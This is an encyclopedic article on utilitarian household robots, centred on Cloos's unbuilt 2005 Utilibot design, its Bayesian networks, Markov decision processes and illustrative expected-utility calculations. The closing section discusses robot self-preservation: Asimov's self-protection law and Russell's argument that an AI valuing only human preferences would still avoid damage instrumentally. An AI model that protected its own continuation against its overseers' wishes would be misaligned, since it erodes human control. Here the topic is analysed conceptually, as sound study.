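# Utilitarian robots: the Utilibot and other proposals for machines that maximize human welfare

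## What a utilitarian robot is

A utilitarian robot is a machine that chooses its actions by their expected effect on people's welfare. Computer scientists and philosophers have discussed such machines since at least 1991, mostly as an alternative to robots that obey a fixed list of commands. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) describes in some detail the Utilibot, a household robot that existed only as a design and would do chores and watch over its user's health.

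One of the Utilibot's chores would be mopping the kitchen floor. A wet floor can cause a fall, so the robot would have to decide whether to mop now or later. It would base the decision on foot-traffic patterns, its past observations of the user and the user's calendar, whereas a simpler machine would run on a timer. If that information wasn't enough, it would ask whether the user expected to be in the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. It would then mop when the user was least likely to cross the floor before it dried.

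To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a clean floor is worth 5 units of welfare at breakfast and 4 at mid-morning, and a fall reduces welfare by 500. At breakfast the user has a 30% chance of walking in while the floor is wet, and a 5% chance of falling if they do, so the risk of a fall is 1.5%. By mid-morning the user is usually out, so the chance of walking in drops to 2% and the risk of a fall to 0.1%. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. Mopping at breakfast scores 5 − 0.015 × 500 = −2.5, and mopping at mid-morning scores 4 − 0.001 × 500 = 3.5, so the robot waits. If a fall reduced welfare by less than about 71 units, the robot would mop at breakfast. Under this method, the robot may take any risk if the expected benefit is large enough, and the quality of its decisions is limited by the accuracy of the values and probabilities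 it uses.

### Act utilitarianism

The moral theory behind this way of choosing is act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative produces more total welfare. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) imagines the whole world that would follow from each act open to the agent and ranks those worlds by the welfare they contain. If one world ranks highest, the act that leads to it is obligatory and every other act is wrong. If several tie for the top, the agent may do any of the acts that lead to them. The ranking counts the welfare of any being, anywhere, at any time, and nothing else, so a broken promise or a crime matters only through its effects on welfare.

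Eggleston also breaks the theory into three claims. Welfarism holds that only wellbeing makes a state of affairs good. Sum-ranking holds that goodness depends on total wellbeing, however unevenly it is distributed. Act consequentialism holds that an act is right when its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. A critic of utilitarian robots can reject one of these claims and accept the others. For example, someone who objects to a robot injuring one person to spare five others may care about welfare as much as any utilitarian does and reject only sum-ranking. The theory also doesn't specify what wellbeing consists of, so a designer has to choose a definition, such as pleasure, satisfied desire or good health.

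Cloos limited the first version of the Utilibot to a single user, so it only partly met this standard. An act utilitarian in Eggleston's sense would also have to consider effects on others, such as visitors, neighbours who can hear the machine, and pets.

Nobody can work out every effect of every available act on everyone for all time, so act utilitarianism looks unusable as a set of instructions. Utilitarians reply by separating a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to choose. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that the practical objections fail because they confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* quotes the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick to similar effect, and adds two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of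 a golf ball, but golfers don't need to calculate forces before they swing. Investments are judged by their total return, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it.

Cloos relied on this reply. The Utilibot would use utilitarianism as its standard of right action and decision theory as its procedure, choosing the act with the highest expected utility given the evidence so far. This answers the charge of impossibility, but Cloos still had the robot calculate, whereas utilitarians who distinguish the standard from the procedure generally use the distinction to advise people against calculating. People miscalculate, take too long, and tend to settle uncertain predictions in their own favour, so most of them would do more good by habitually keeping promises and telling the truth.

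One defence draws on Eggleston's account, in which the ideal procedure for an agent is whichever one would produce the most welfare if that agent used it. A robot may be quicker than a person and have no interests of its own to favour. But this makes the choice of procedure an empirical matter. If a robot with a short list of fixed rules caused fewer injuries than one that computed expected utilities, a consistent utilitarian would have to install the rules.

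Expected utility also differs from the theory's strict wording, under which actual results decide whether an act was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. Others judge acts by their foreseeable or likely consequences, and so hold that she did nothing wrong. A robot is in much the same position if it mops an empty kitchen and its user unexpectedly comes home ill and slips. Designers can program only for expected results, so the dispute matters less for building the robot than for judging it afterwards. A single fall, or a month without one, does not prove whether the robot chose well.

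### Networks, decision processes and policies

The mopping sum needed probabilities. In Cloos's design they come from Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities: arrows run into each variable from its "parents", the variables it directly depends on, and a table gives its probability for every combination of the parents' values. artint.info's *Belief Networks*, part of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, states the rule that holds the diagram together:

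P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A network can need far fewer entries than a full table. For ten yes-or-no variables, a full table has 1,024 entries, while a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 80.

The smallest useful Bayesian network has two variables and one arrow, from WetFloor to Fall. Suppose that the floor is wet for 10% of crossings, that 5% of wet crossings end in a fall, and that 0.1% of dry ones do. The robot can use the network to predict the risk of a fall if it mops, or to infer the likely cause after a fall. If the user has fallen, the chance that the floor was wet is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0009), or about 85%. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram at successive moments and adds arrows from each moment to the next, so it can represent that a floor known to be wet at 9:00 is probably still wet at 9:05 and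 probably dry by 10:00.

Such a network yields estimates, but the robot still has to choose what to do, often many times in a row. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. artint.info's *Decision Processes* gives a very small example, in which Sam is healthy or sick each weekend and can either relax or party.

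| State | Action | Reward this weekend | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 95% |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 70% |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 50% |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 10% |

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. With two states and two actions, Sam has four policies to choose from: always relax, always party, party only when healthy, or party only when sick. If each weekend counts for 80% as much as the one before it, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. For a healthy Sam who follows the best policy from next weekend on, partying now is worth 35.71 in total, only slightly more than the 35.10 for relaxing now. If the 80% is raised to 98% and the table stays the same, always relaxing becomes the best policy. How much illness Sam should accept for the sake of a party therefore depends on a percentage that the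 modeller has to choose and that is unrelated to parties or illness. The same is true of a robot that weighs its user's comfort today against the user's health next year.

The model assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. If yesterday's floor polish makes today's wet floor more slippery, the state description has to include the polish, so descriptions grow quickly. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011; first published in a journal in 1999), a survey that Cloos cites, gives the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. The six features that describe its world, including its location, the tidiness of the lab and whether anyone has asked for coffee, combine into 400 states. Its sensor also misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time.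 This makes the problem partially observable, meaning that the robot cannot be sure which state it is in and has to act on probabilities over states.

A decision-theoretic robot is utilitarian when its rewards stand for people's welfare and its policy maximizes the expected total of those rewards. The mathematics requires neither condition. A designer can attach rewards to anything, such as the mail and coffee that earn the office robot its rewards. A designer also doesn't have to maximize a sum, and Boutilier and colleagues mention judging a robot instead by whether it reaches its goal with sufficient probability while avoiding disastrous states with near certainty.

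### From Asimov's laws to the 2005 symposium

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. In a story of 1942 Isaac Asimov gave them three laws: a robot may not injure a human being or, by inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper for a workshop in Florida, asked about real machines: "When our mobile robots are free-ranging how ought they to behave?" Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, dismissed Asimov's answer as "laws for slaves" and wanted robots that behaved more like ethical people. To reason as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, a robot would need four things:

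1. a description of how things currently stand around it;
2. a procedure for listing what it could do next;
3. a model that forecasts the outcome of each option;
4. a measure of how good each of those outcomes would be.

In the kitchen, meeting these requirements means knowing that the floor is dirty and the user is at breakfast, listing the options (mop, wait, ask), estimating the chance of a fall under each, and weighing a fall against a clean floor. Gips placed the ethics in the fourth requirement, evaluation, where the robot would add up each person's welfare using some set of weights. He treated the third, prediction, as an extremely hard programming problem. This division is a little too neat, because the first two requirements also have ethical consequences. A robot that doesn't list asking the user as an option can never choose it, and a robot that leaves a visitor out of its description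 of the room gives the visitor's safety no weight, however it evaluates outcomes.

Gips did not endorse the consequentialist design, though it might seem the most "scientific" option. He saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in predicting people's happiness in a form that a machine could add up or even compare. Explicit moral rules, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten, seemed more promising to him, though a robot would still need a way to settle conflicts between them.

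Cloos cites a count of 1.2 million household robots sold by 2003. The Utilibot paper appeared at a symposium on machine ethics that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes the field as a combination of computer science and moral philosophy, concerned with how machines behave towards their users and other machines. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired the meeting, which the author note to the Andersons' article *Robot Be Good* calls the first international symposium on machine ethics. Other papers covered Asimov's laws, duty-based machine ethics and the use of formal logic to make robots ethical (AAAI, 2005). The field was still small fifteen years later, when Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for work that built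 an ethical machine, or described one in enough detail to build, and found 48 machines.

Cloos argued against the approach to safety used in the Care-O-bot, a robot assistant for elderly and disabled people that was already in development. It relied on duplicate sensors, an assessment of what would happen if a system failed, and restrictions on its movement during certain actions. Cloos called this "hard coding" and thought it would be inadequate in the long term, as robots became more autonomous. The contrast fits the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents, which Tolmeijer and colleagues report. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, has safety in its design but no ethics in its software. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to make decisions, as the Utilibot would have done.

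Four positions recur in the debate that followed. Cloos thinks a robot should maximize the health and safety of the person it serves. On a more demanding view, it should count everyone's welfare equally and give no weight to its own. Critics of both positions reply that a robot should not sacrifice one person's welfare for another's gain, and Christopher Grau, who also had a paper at the symposium, concludes that robots should not treat humans as a utilitarian would. Others would set safety limits or moral rules in advance, which the robot must follow whatever the expected benefit of breaking them.

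## The Utilibot: a household robot built to maximize its user's health

Cloos started from the dangers of ordinary homes. He cites a report on home safety in America, which found that accidents at home cause 12 million nonfatal injuries a year and most often kill through falls, poisonings, and fires or burns. A robot that mops, cooks and handles cleaning products does work that can cause all of these. But the injuries in the report happened in homes without such robots, so a robot that merely avoided causing accidents would probably leave most of the harm in place. For the same reason, the figure doesn't measure how much danger a robot would add. Cloos wanted the Utilibot to do more than avoid causing accidents, and not to miss a chance to save a life through inaction.

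### Safety through morality

Household robots would also be hard to predict. An appliance repeats the same operation, but an autonomous robot adapts to its surroundings and learns new tasks. Some of its behaviour depends on how its program interacts with the house, so nobody can predict it from the code alone. In research from the time, Alexander Stoytchev and Ronald Arkin had given a robot artificial moods. Frustration made it stop its task, and anger made it warn a person to leave it alone. Cloos worried that a robot with moods like these that also learned by imitating people might pick up threatening behaviour in a home where people abused it.

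He concluded that safety should come from the robot's own choices. Whatever its task, the robot should be able to work out which action best protected the person it served. He called this "safety through morality" and proposed it as an alternative to both the fixed precautions of the Care-O-bot and what he called the laissez-faire approach of assuming that robots pose no threat and that any safety problems will resolve themselves as the machines develop.

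The Utilibot only partly addresses the worry about learning. Its designers would set the utilities and the robot would revise only its probabilities, so a few months with an abusive family could not teach it to value threats. But the danger Cloos described would arise in the larger learning system, which would let the robot acquire new behaviour and which he left to future research.

Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, had said that robots could not obey Asimov's laws because nobody could build one perceptive enough to recognize "injury" or "harm". Cloos found this ironic, because in the 1980s Brooks had shown that simple reactive controllers, with no central reasoning, could together produce behaviour that looked intelligent. Cloos thought a robot might likewise begin to act ethically without understanding any ethical principle. The comparison is loose, because the Utilibot would deliberate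 from a detailed central model of the user and the house, which Brooks's robots did not have. The more practical answer to Brooks was that a robot doesn't need the concept of harm if it can read a pulse, a blood pressure and a heart trace, and if its designers have already marked some readings as worse than others.

Cloos based the measurements on a theory of wellbeing. He called his approach eudaimonic, after the Greek word for flourishing, and used a definition from psychology in which wellbeing is the degree to which a person is fully functioning. For the first version, he narrowed this to the functioning of the body.

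### Omniscience and intractability

Two objections from earlier work on machine ethics applied to any robot based on act utilitarianism. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen had pointed out that the theory requires the act that will actually have the best results, which only an omniscient agent could identify beforehand. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had argued that no machine could calculate, in time to act, all the consequences of every possible action for everyone affected.

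Cloos answered both by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Utilitarianism is the standard for judging the Utilibot's actions, and the robot uses decision theory to choose them. He expected the robot's predictions to improve as it collected observations.

A robot can maximize expected utility without knowing the future, which answers the objection that it would need to be omniscient. But this does much less to make the calculation tractable, because using expected results instead of actual ones adds probabilities and removes nothing. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a user and a kitchen can combine in more than a billion ways, and Cloos conceded that accounting for every combination of variables would be impossible.

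The calculation would be manageable because the first Utilibot would consider only one person, a handful of emergencies and three chores, in a laboratory full of sensors. The robot would find the best action within that small model, but the action might be a poor one if the designers had left out something important. Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, has since studied machine ethics through computational complexity, the theory of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and describes a trade-off between optimality and efficiency. The restrictions on Utilibot 1.0 are one way to gain efficiency at the risk of choosing a worse action.

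### What the first version would do

Utilibot 1.0 would train in a controlled setting such as PlaceLab, an MIT research home that monitored its occupant and indoor environment. The user would fill in a medical questionnaire on topics including past illnesses, family history, smoking, drinking and current medicines. The user would also wear a CPOD, a wireless monitor developed by NASA that sends an electrocardiogram (ECG) and readings of blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. After a short period of monitoring, the robot would have a baseline for that person and could detect a decline from it.

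The robot would do three chores, each of which puts the user at risk of a common type of fatal accident. Mopping the floor can cause a fall. Making tea can cause a burn or a fire, so the robot must check that no burner is still on and no gas is leaking. Cleaning the kitchen countertop can cause poisoning if the cleaner gets onto food. The chores are a sensible test of the idea because a robot that did them efficiently but ignored the user would sometimes hurt someone.

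Meanwhile it would watch for heart attacks, strokes and arrhythmias, which are disorders of heart rhythm. People often take a heart attack for indigestion, and some have strokes in their sleep, so a robot that noticed early could shorten the wait for treatment. Once it recognized an emergency it would take four actions:

- call the emergency medical service (ContactEMS);
- give the user a chewable aspirin;
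- give oxygen through a mask;
- transmit the user's vital signs to the dispatcher or hospital.

Cloos described these actions as non-threatening, though aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. He also presented them as the robot's standard response whenever it recognizes an emergency. This is close to the "hard coding" he criticized in the Care-O-bot, except that a probabilistic model determines when the routine starts.

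### The Wellnet

Cloos calls the Utilibot's four-part decision software the Wellnet, short for "well-being software network". It would be the slow, deliberating part of the robot's control system, while a separate reactive layer would handle movements that could not wait for a calculation.

| Module | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| User Network | Questionnaire, medical statistics, vital signs, symptoms | Probabilities for the user's present and next state of health |
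| Environment Network | Sensor readings, data on poisons and household hazards | Probabilities of injury, and a map of where injuries are likely |
| Decision Network | Both sets of probabilities, the robot's own state, possible actions | A single model that connects actions with outcomes and utilities |
| Wellnet Planner | That model, plus rewards | A policy |

#### The User Network

Suppose that a user with high blood pressure, who has already had one stroke, says that one side of their face has gone numb. Cloos writes the question for the User Network like this:

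P(Stroke | PriorStroke = true, Diabetes = false, Hypertension = true, ECGStroke = true, Numbness = true)

This is the probability of a stroke given everything to the right of the bar. The information about the earlier stroke, high blood pressure and absence of diabetes comes from the questionnaire. The monitor provides the ECG pattern, and the user reports the numbness. The ECG changes that Cloos associates with a stroke resemble those of a heart attack, so the pattern raises the probability of both, and the other symptoms are needed to distinguish between them.

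Cloos does not work out an answer, but invented figures can illustrate the calculation. Suppose someone with this history has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the middle of a stroke on a given morning. Suppose also that the ECG pattern is 20 times as common during a stroke as at other times, that numbness is 30 times as common, and that the two signs are otherwise unrelated. Together they multiply the odds by 600, which raises the probability to about 6%. If the user's speech then begins to slur, and slurring is 10 times as common during a stroke, the probability rises to about 38%. A stroke is still less likely than not, despite these alarming signs, because strokes are so rare at any given moment.

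The real figures would come from specialists, case studies and statistical reports. Cloos quotes figures that high blood pressure multiplies the risk of stroke by four and that atrial fibrillation, a type of arrhythmia, multiplies it by about five. Such published figures usually cover one risk factor at a time, but the network requires a probability for each combination of factors. For a user with both conditions, a designer could multiply four by five and enter a twentyfold risk, but that is correct only if neither condition changes the effect of the other.

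The network is a dynamic Bayesian network, which tracks the user's health over time using a starting estimate, a transition model of how health tends to change from one moment to the next, and a sensor model of which readings each state of health tends to produce. Cloos would update it by particle filtering. The computer keeps a large collection of guesses, called particles, each describing one complete state the user might be in. With every new reading, it moves each particle forward according to the transition model, gives more weight to particles that fit the reading, and draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. The share of particles in which the user is having a stroke is the estimated probability of a stroke.

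Cloos chose this method for its efficiency, and its estimates approach the exact answer as the number of particles grows. With too few particles, however, it can miss rare emergencies. If the chance of a stroke is 1 in 10,000, a basic filter with 1,000 particles will contain no stroke about nine times in ten. The estimated chance of a stroke is then zero, and no ECG reading can raise it, because a reading only reweights existing particles. The designers would need far more particles, or a method that deliberately kept some on unlikely but deadly states.

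#### The Environment Network

The Environment Network applies the same mathematics to the house. It contains probabilities such as P(Fall | WetFloor) and P(Poisoning | CarbonMonoxide), along with information about medicines, cleaning products, gases, sharp objects and appliances. From these it builds a map of hazards, so the robot can estimate, for example, the chance of a fall in the kitchen when its floor is wet.

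The module could also help with the suspected stroke. A high carbon monoxide reading would offer another explanation for some of the user's symptoms, and the map could show a wet kitchen floor before the robot hurried across it. Cloos proposed to test the module by bringing new products and hazards into the house. The robot would have to recognize each one as a danger, link it to the harm it could cause, and update the map.

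#### The Decision Network

The Decision Network combines the estimates from both networks with the robot's possible actions and how good or bad their results would be. The actions come from an auxiliary Task Network, which stores chores as small steps, each with preconditions and effects. In making tea, for example, the step of heating water requires water and a hot stove, and results in hot water. The Decision Network selects only the steps that suit the present situation, which keeps the list of options short.

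The utilities range from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. If a body temperature of 108°F or more means death, it scores −1000, and a high fever of 104°F might score −800. Cloos argued that the scale is not arbitrary because optimal readings, such as a blood pressure of 120/80, are facts about the human species. However, biology does not establish that a high fever is four-fifths as bad as death. Since nobody could list every combination of readings, he proposed a multiattribute utility function, which scores each kind of damage separately and combines the scores.

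The robot can use these utilities to decide whether a 6% chance of a stroke justifies a call. Suppose an early call improves the outcome of a real stroke by 300 points and a false alarm reduces utility by 10. The expected benefit of calling is 0.06 × 300 = 18 and the expected loss is 0.94 × 10 = 9.4, so the robot should call. It should do so whenever the probability of a stroke exceeds about 3%.

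The mopping decision works in the same way. Cloos describes it without numbers, so the figures in this table are illustrative:

| | Mop now | Mop later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user walks on the wet floor | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of a fall if they do | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a fall | 400 | 400 |
| Expected harm | 4 | 0.4 |
| Value of a clean floor | 2 | 1.8 |
| Expected utility | −2 | +1.4 |

The robot waits, and would mop now only if the chance of the user walking in fell below 3%. The 20% and the 2% come from the user's calendar, past habits and the pattern of foot traffic, and the 5% comes from the Environment Network.

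The table also gives the value of asking the user about their plans first. If the answer is always accurate, there is an 80% chance that the user says no and the robot can mop at once without risk, gaining 2, and a 20% chance that the user says yes and the robot waits, gaining 1.4. The expected gain is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.88, compared with 1.4 if the robot doesn't ask. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the harm of interrupting the user is less than 0.48 points, and a robot that ignored this harm would ask about everything.

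One line of the table does not come from the health scale. A clean floor has little effect on anyone's vital signs, and mopping carries some risk of injury, so a robot designed only to optimize those readings would not mop. The designers must therefore give chores some value of their own, and Cloos allows for this by attaching a fixed positive reward to the robot's goal. Someone still has to decide how much risk of injury a clean floor is worth, which cannot be determined from vital signs.

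#### The Planner

The Decision Network can find the best single action, but household tasks and emergencies both require a series of actions. The Wellnet Planner therefore turns the network into a Markov decision process with a starting state, a transition model, and a reward R(s) for being in each state. The transition model T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The planner then uses policy iteration to look for the best policy.

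Policy iteration starts with any policy, even a bad one. The first step is to calculate the long-term value U(s) of every state if the robot keeps to that policy:

U(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × U(s′)

Here *a* is the policy's action in state *s*, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is the discount on later rewards, like the 80% in the example of Sam's weekends. The next step is to check whether a different action in each state would have a higher value, and to change the policy if so. The two steps repeat until the policy stops changing. In a finite problem with γ below 1, this always happens, and the final policy is the best one for the model.

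Cleaning a countertop can serve as a small example, again with invented numbers and, for simplicity, no discount. The counter is dirty and has fruit on it. Each stage of work has a reward of −0.1, a clean counter has a reward of +2, and sprayed fruit has a reward of −50. The initial policy is to spray at once. Under this policy, a dirty counter without fruit is worth −0.1 + 2 = 1.9, but a dirty counter with fruit is worth −0.1 − 50 = −50.1. Moving the fruit first is better because it leads to the state worth 1.9, so the policy changes to "move the fruit, then spray", and the counter with fruit is now worth −0.1 + 1.9 = 1.8. Another round of checking produces no improvement, so the calculation stops.

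Cloos proposed this kind of negative reward for spraying food. During training, the robot would have to connect spraying with the later harm, since people who eat the food may be poisoned. A large enough benefit could outweigh the penalty. The penalty is also a substitute for the harm itself, so if the planner already predicted the poisoning and gave it a large negative value, a separate penalty would count the same harm twice. The penalty is useful when the planner's forecast stops before someone eats the food, and it then has to be about as large as the harm it replaces.

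In an emergency, the rewards would be more extreme. If the user is having a stroke, finding the phone or the user earns a large positive reward and every other state a large negative one, so that the robot doesn't take what Cloos calls the "long route". The size of those rewards determines how much risk the robot takes. For example, the robot might have to choose between a 20-second path through a cluttered room, with a 2% chance of getting stuck, and a clear path that takes 60 seconds. If the penalty is 1,000 points for getting stuck and 1 point for each second of delay, the expected penalty is 20 + 20 = 40 points for the cluttered path and 60 for the clear one, so the robot goes through the clutter. If the penalty for each second is 0.1 points, the expected penalties are 22 and 6, so it takes the clear path.

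The suspected stroke also shows a mismatch between the Planner and the rest of the Wellnet. The Planner's Markov decision process assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, but the User Network gives only a probability of a stroke. Cloos relied on the laboratory's sensors to make everything relevant observable, but no sensor observes a stroke directly. If the Planner assumed the most likely state was true, it would treat a user with a 38% chance of a stroke as healthy, although calling for help is worthwhile above 3%. It would also never choose to ask a question, because an agent that already knows the state learns nothing from the answer. The Decision Network can handle both problems for a single choice, but a sequence of choices requires a planner that works with probabilities over states, which Cloos introduced only in the second version.

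### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

That planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the policy depends on the robot's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state. Utilibot 2.0 could therefore cope with faulty sensors and with fewer sensors in the home, but it would need much more computation. If the only question were whether the user is having a stroke, the belief would be a single number, and the policy could be as simple as calling for help when that number is above 3%. With many states, the belief becomes a long list of probabilities, and finding a good policy is far harder.

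Version 2.0 would also change what the robot maximizes. Version 1.0 equates wellbeing with bodily health, whereas version 2.0 would measure utility by pleasure and pain, as Jeremy Bentham did. Cloos planned to use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's concept of experienced utility, which values an experience by how it feels from moment to moment, together with a questionnaire such as the RAND 36-item health survey. The two are hard to combine because most of the survey covers the past four weeks, not how a person feels at a given moment.

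Measuring pleasure and pain could also reverse some of the robot's decisions. If a user with high blood pressure loves salty soup, version 1.0 would count each bowl as harmful, while version 2.0 would weigh the user's enjoyment against the harm. Version 2.0 would also act as a health adviser. It could suggest and monitor exercise, read e-books aloud, or listen and reflect back what the user says about their feelings. It would also watch for more emergencies and conditions, including choking, drowning, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease.

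In version 3.0, wellbeing would come close to happiness in the ordinary sense. Much of people's happiness depends on their relations with others, so Cloos added a second person to the robot's calculations, along with game theory, which analyses how people choose when the result for each depends on what the others do. Game theory could help the robot predict that one partner will come into the wet kitchen because the other is there, but it doesn't determine how much each partner's welfare should count. If both fall ill at once and the robot carries a single oxygen tank, it needs a rule for comparing and combining their interests, and Cloos's sketch doesn't give one. A utilitarian would ordinarily add the two together. Most critics of utilitarianism attack this adding of welfare across people, but the issue arises only in the last and briefest part of the project.

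### Whether anyone built it

Cloos does not report building the robot or testing its software. He assumes that the robot can already see, move around, handle objects and talk to people, and cites work on each skill. In one proposed test, researchers would feed the robot simulated ECG readings while the user acted out the symptoms of a stroke. This could show whether the User Network recognizes a textbook case, but not how often it would raise false alarms over months of ordinary life, which matters a great deal because real strokes are rare.

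Tolmeijer and colleagues call the description of the Utilibot "a realistic thought experiment" and record no evaluation of it. More than half of the work they surveyed had either no evaluation or only an informal one. The Utilibot was the only one of the 48 machines in the survey to rely on probabilistic reasoning alone. Most designers of ethical machines preferred logic, rules or a direct comparison of scores, which are easier to build but less useful when it is uncertain whether the user is ill.

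Cloos does not appear to have continued the project. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists four later works by him, on knowledge, justified belief, moral responsibility and philosophical method. His UC Santa Barbara staff page describes him as a lecturer in philosophy specializing in epistemology and ethics, and does not mention robotics.

*Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Van Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017), from another group, proposed the closest successor, a home robot that uses Soar, an established software architecture for reasoning and decision-making. As Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, the robot has information about the members of a family. When one of them makes a request, it scores each possible response against each of Asimov's laws and chooses the response with the highest total. It may obey, refuse, or suggest an alternative.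 The design is utilitarian in that it maximizes a total score, but the scores measure how well an action fits the laws, whereas the Utilibot's would measure health. Adding the scores also changes Asimov's scheme, in which preventing harm always comes before obedience. A high enough score for obedience can outweigh a low one for preventing harm, unless the designers set the numbers to rule this out.

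A year later, four of the same researchers and one new colleague did report experiments. *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot agent that delivers food and responds to emergencies, particularly for elderly and ill people. It ranks requests by the family's circumstances and the urgency of the situation, and recommends a different food if the one requested doesn't suit the user's health. The experiments confirmed that its decisions complied with both the original and the modified laws. They didn't test whether living with the robot would make anyone healthier, which is what a test of the Utilibot would need to show.

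Recent research on household robots tends to start from models trained on large amounts of text and images rather than from a hand-written utility scale. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten such models that roboticists use as planners. They generated 8,707 household scenes, each with an image, a description of the robot's task and a set of reasonable actions that favour different values. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can clean up the water or try to comfort her. Utilibot 1.0 could quantify the risk of slipping, but it would count her distress only as far as it changed her pulse or blood pressure.

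When not told which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave less weight to privacy. The Utilibot would probably have given privacy little weight too, since it would monitor its user's heart, movements and calendar, and its health scale doesn't include privacy. When Han and colleagues instructed the models to prioritize a value that conflicted with their usual preferences, the models chose a wrong action about 80% of the time on average. By contrast, a designer who wanted privacy to count for more in the Wellnet could add it to the utility function, raise its weight and run policy iteration again. The new policy would reflect the change, though the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give privacy.

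## The case for impartial robots that give themselves no weight

The Utilibot's health scale runs from the user's death to the user's best vital signs, and it has no entry for the robot. In Cloos's design, the Decision Network takes in the robot's internal state and position, but only as evidence about what will happen to the user. A broken robot arm would matter only if it left the user worse off. Cloos doesn't defend this choice, which follows from using a scale based on temperature and blood pressure. Other writers have defended it, or something close to it, by arguing that a machine can be impartial in a way that people can't.

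### Whose welfare goes into the sum

Gips wrote the general form of a consequentialist evaluation as

∑ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or other good that person *i* would have in a given situation, and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. The robot takes the action with the highest sum.

Several moral outlooks differ only in the weight they give each person's welfare. An ethical egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which simplifies the arithmetic but, as Gips puts it, "doesn't make for a pleasant fellow". A universalist, the utilitarian ideal, gives everyone the same weight, including himself. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. Gips also mentions giving higher weights to people who are badly off, as a reply to the complaint that utilitarianism is unjust. Another option he mentions is giving higher weights to people the agent knows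 well, which is probably how most people behave. Like the altruist, a robot with zero self-weight leaves its own welfare out of the sum it maximizes.

Different settings can lead the robot to act differently in the same kitchen fire. Suppose a pan of oil catches fire while the user is in the next room and, for now, that the robot has a welfare of its own, which damage reduces. The robot can smother the flames with its arms, fetch an extinguisher while the smoke spreads, or back away and call the fire service. The figures in this example are invented.

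| Action | Effect on robot | Effect on user | Egoist's sum | Universalist's sum | Altruist's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smother the flames | −60 | 0 | −60 | −60 | 0 |
| Fetch the extinguisher | −5 | −20 | −5 | −25 | −20 |
| Back away and call | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 | −50 |

The egoist backs away, the universalist fetches the extinguisher and the altruist smothers the flames. If the user's weight stays at 1, the robot will smother the flames at any self-weight below about 0.36, so a designer can make a robot self-sacrificing without setting its self-weight to zero. At a self-weight of 0.1, the robot would accept 60 points of damage to itself only to spare the user more than 6 points of harm. At zero, it would accept that damage to spare the user any harm, even a cough.

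Ignoring oneself is also different from being impartial. Utilibot 1.0 gives itself no weight, but it is very partial because it counts only its single user's welfare. If the smoke drifted into the flat upstairs, it would not count the harm there. Most of the arguments below support impartiality and zero self-weight together, without addressing whether one requires the other.

### Why a selfless robot still looks after itself

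A robot with zero self-weight has reason to avoid damage whenever people will need it later. Suppose smothering the fire would put the robot out of action for two weeks. The user would lose chores worth 1 point a day, or 14 points. There is also a 5% chance of a medical emergency in that time, when an early call from the robot would have been worth 300 points, which adds an expected loss of 15. Smothering the flames now scores −29, against −20 for the extinguisher, so the altruistic robot fetches the extinguisher, as the universalist does. If a spare robot could take over the same afternoon, most of the 29-point loss would disappear and the robot would smother the fire with its arms.

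In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes more generally that an AI's only objective should be to realize human preferences as far as possible. According to *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an explanation of Russell's principles, such a machine would attach no value to its own existence but would still avoid damage. Asimov gave his robots a separate law of self-preservation, but Russell's approach wouldn't need one, because a robot would already have a reason to protect itself if being wrecked would stop it from helping people.

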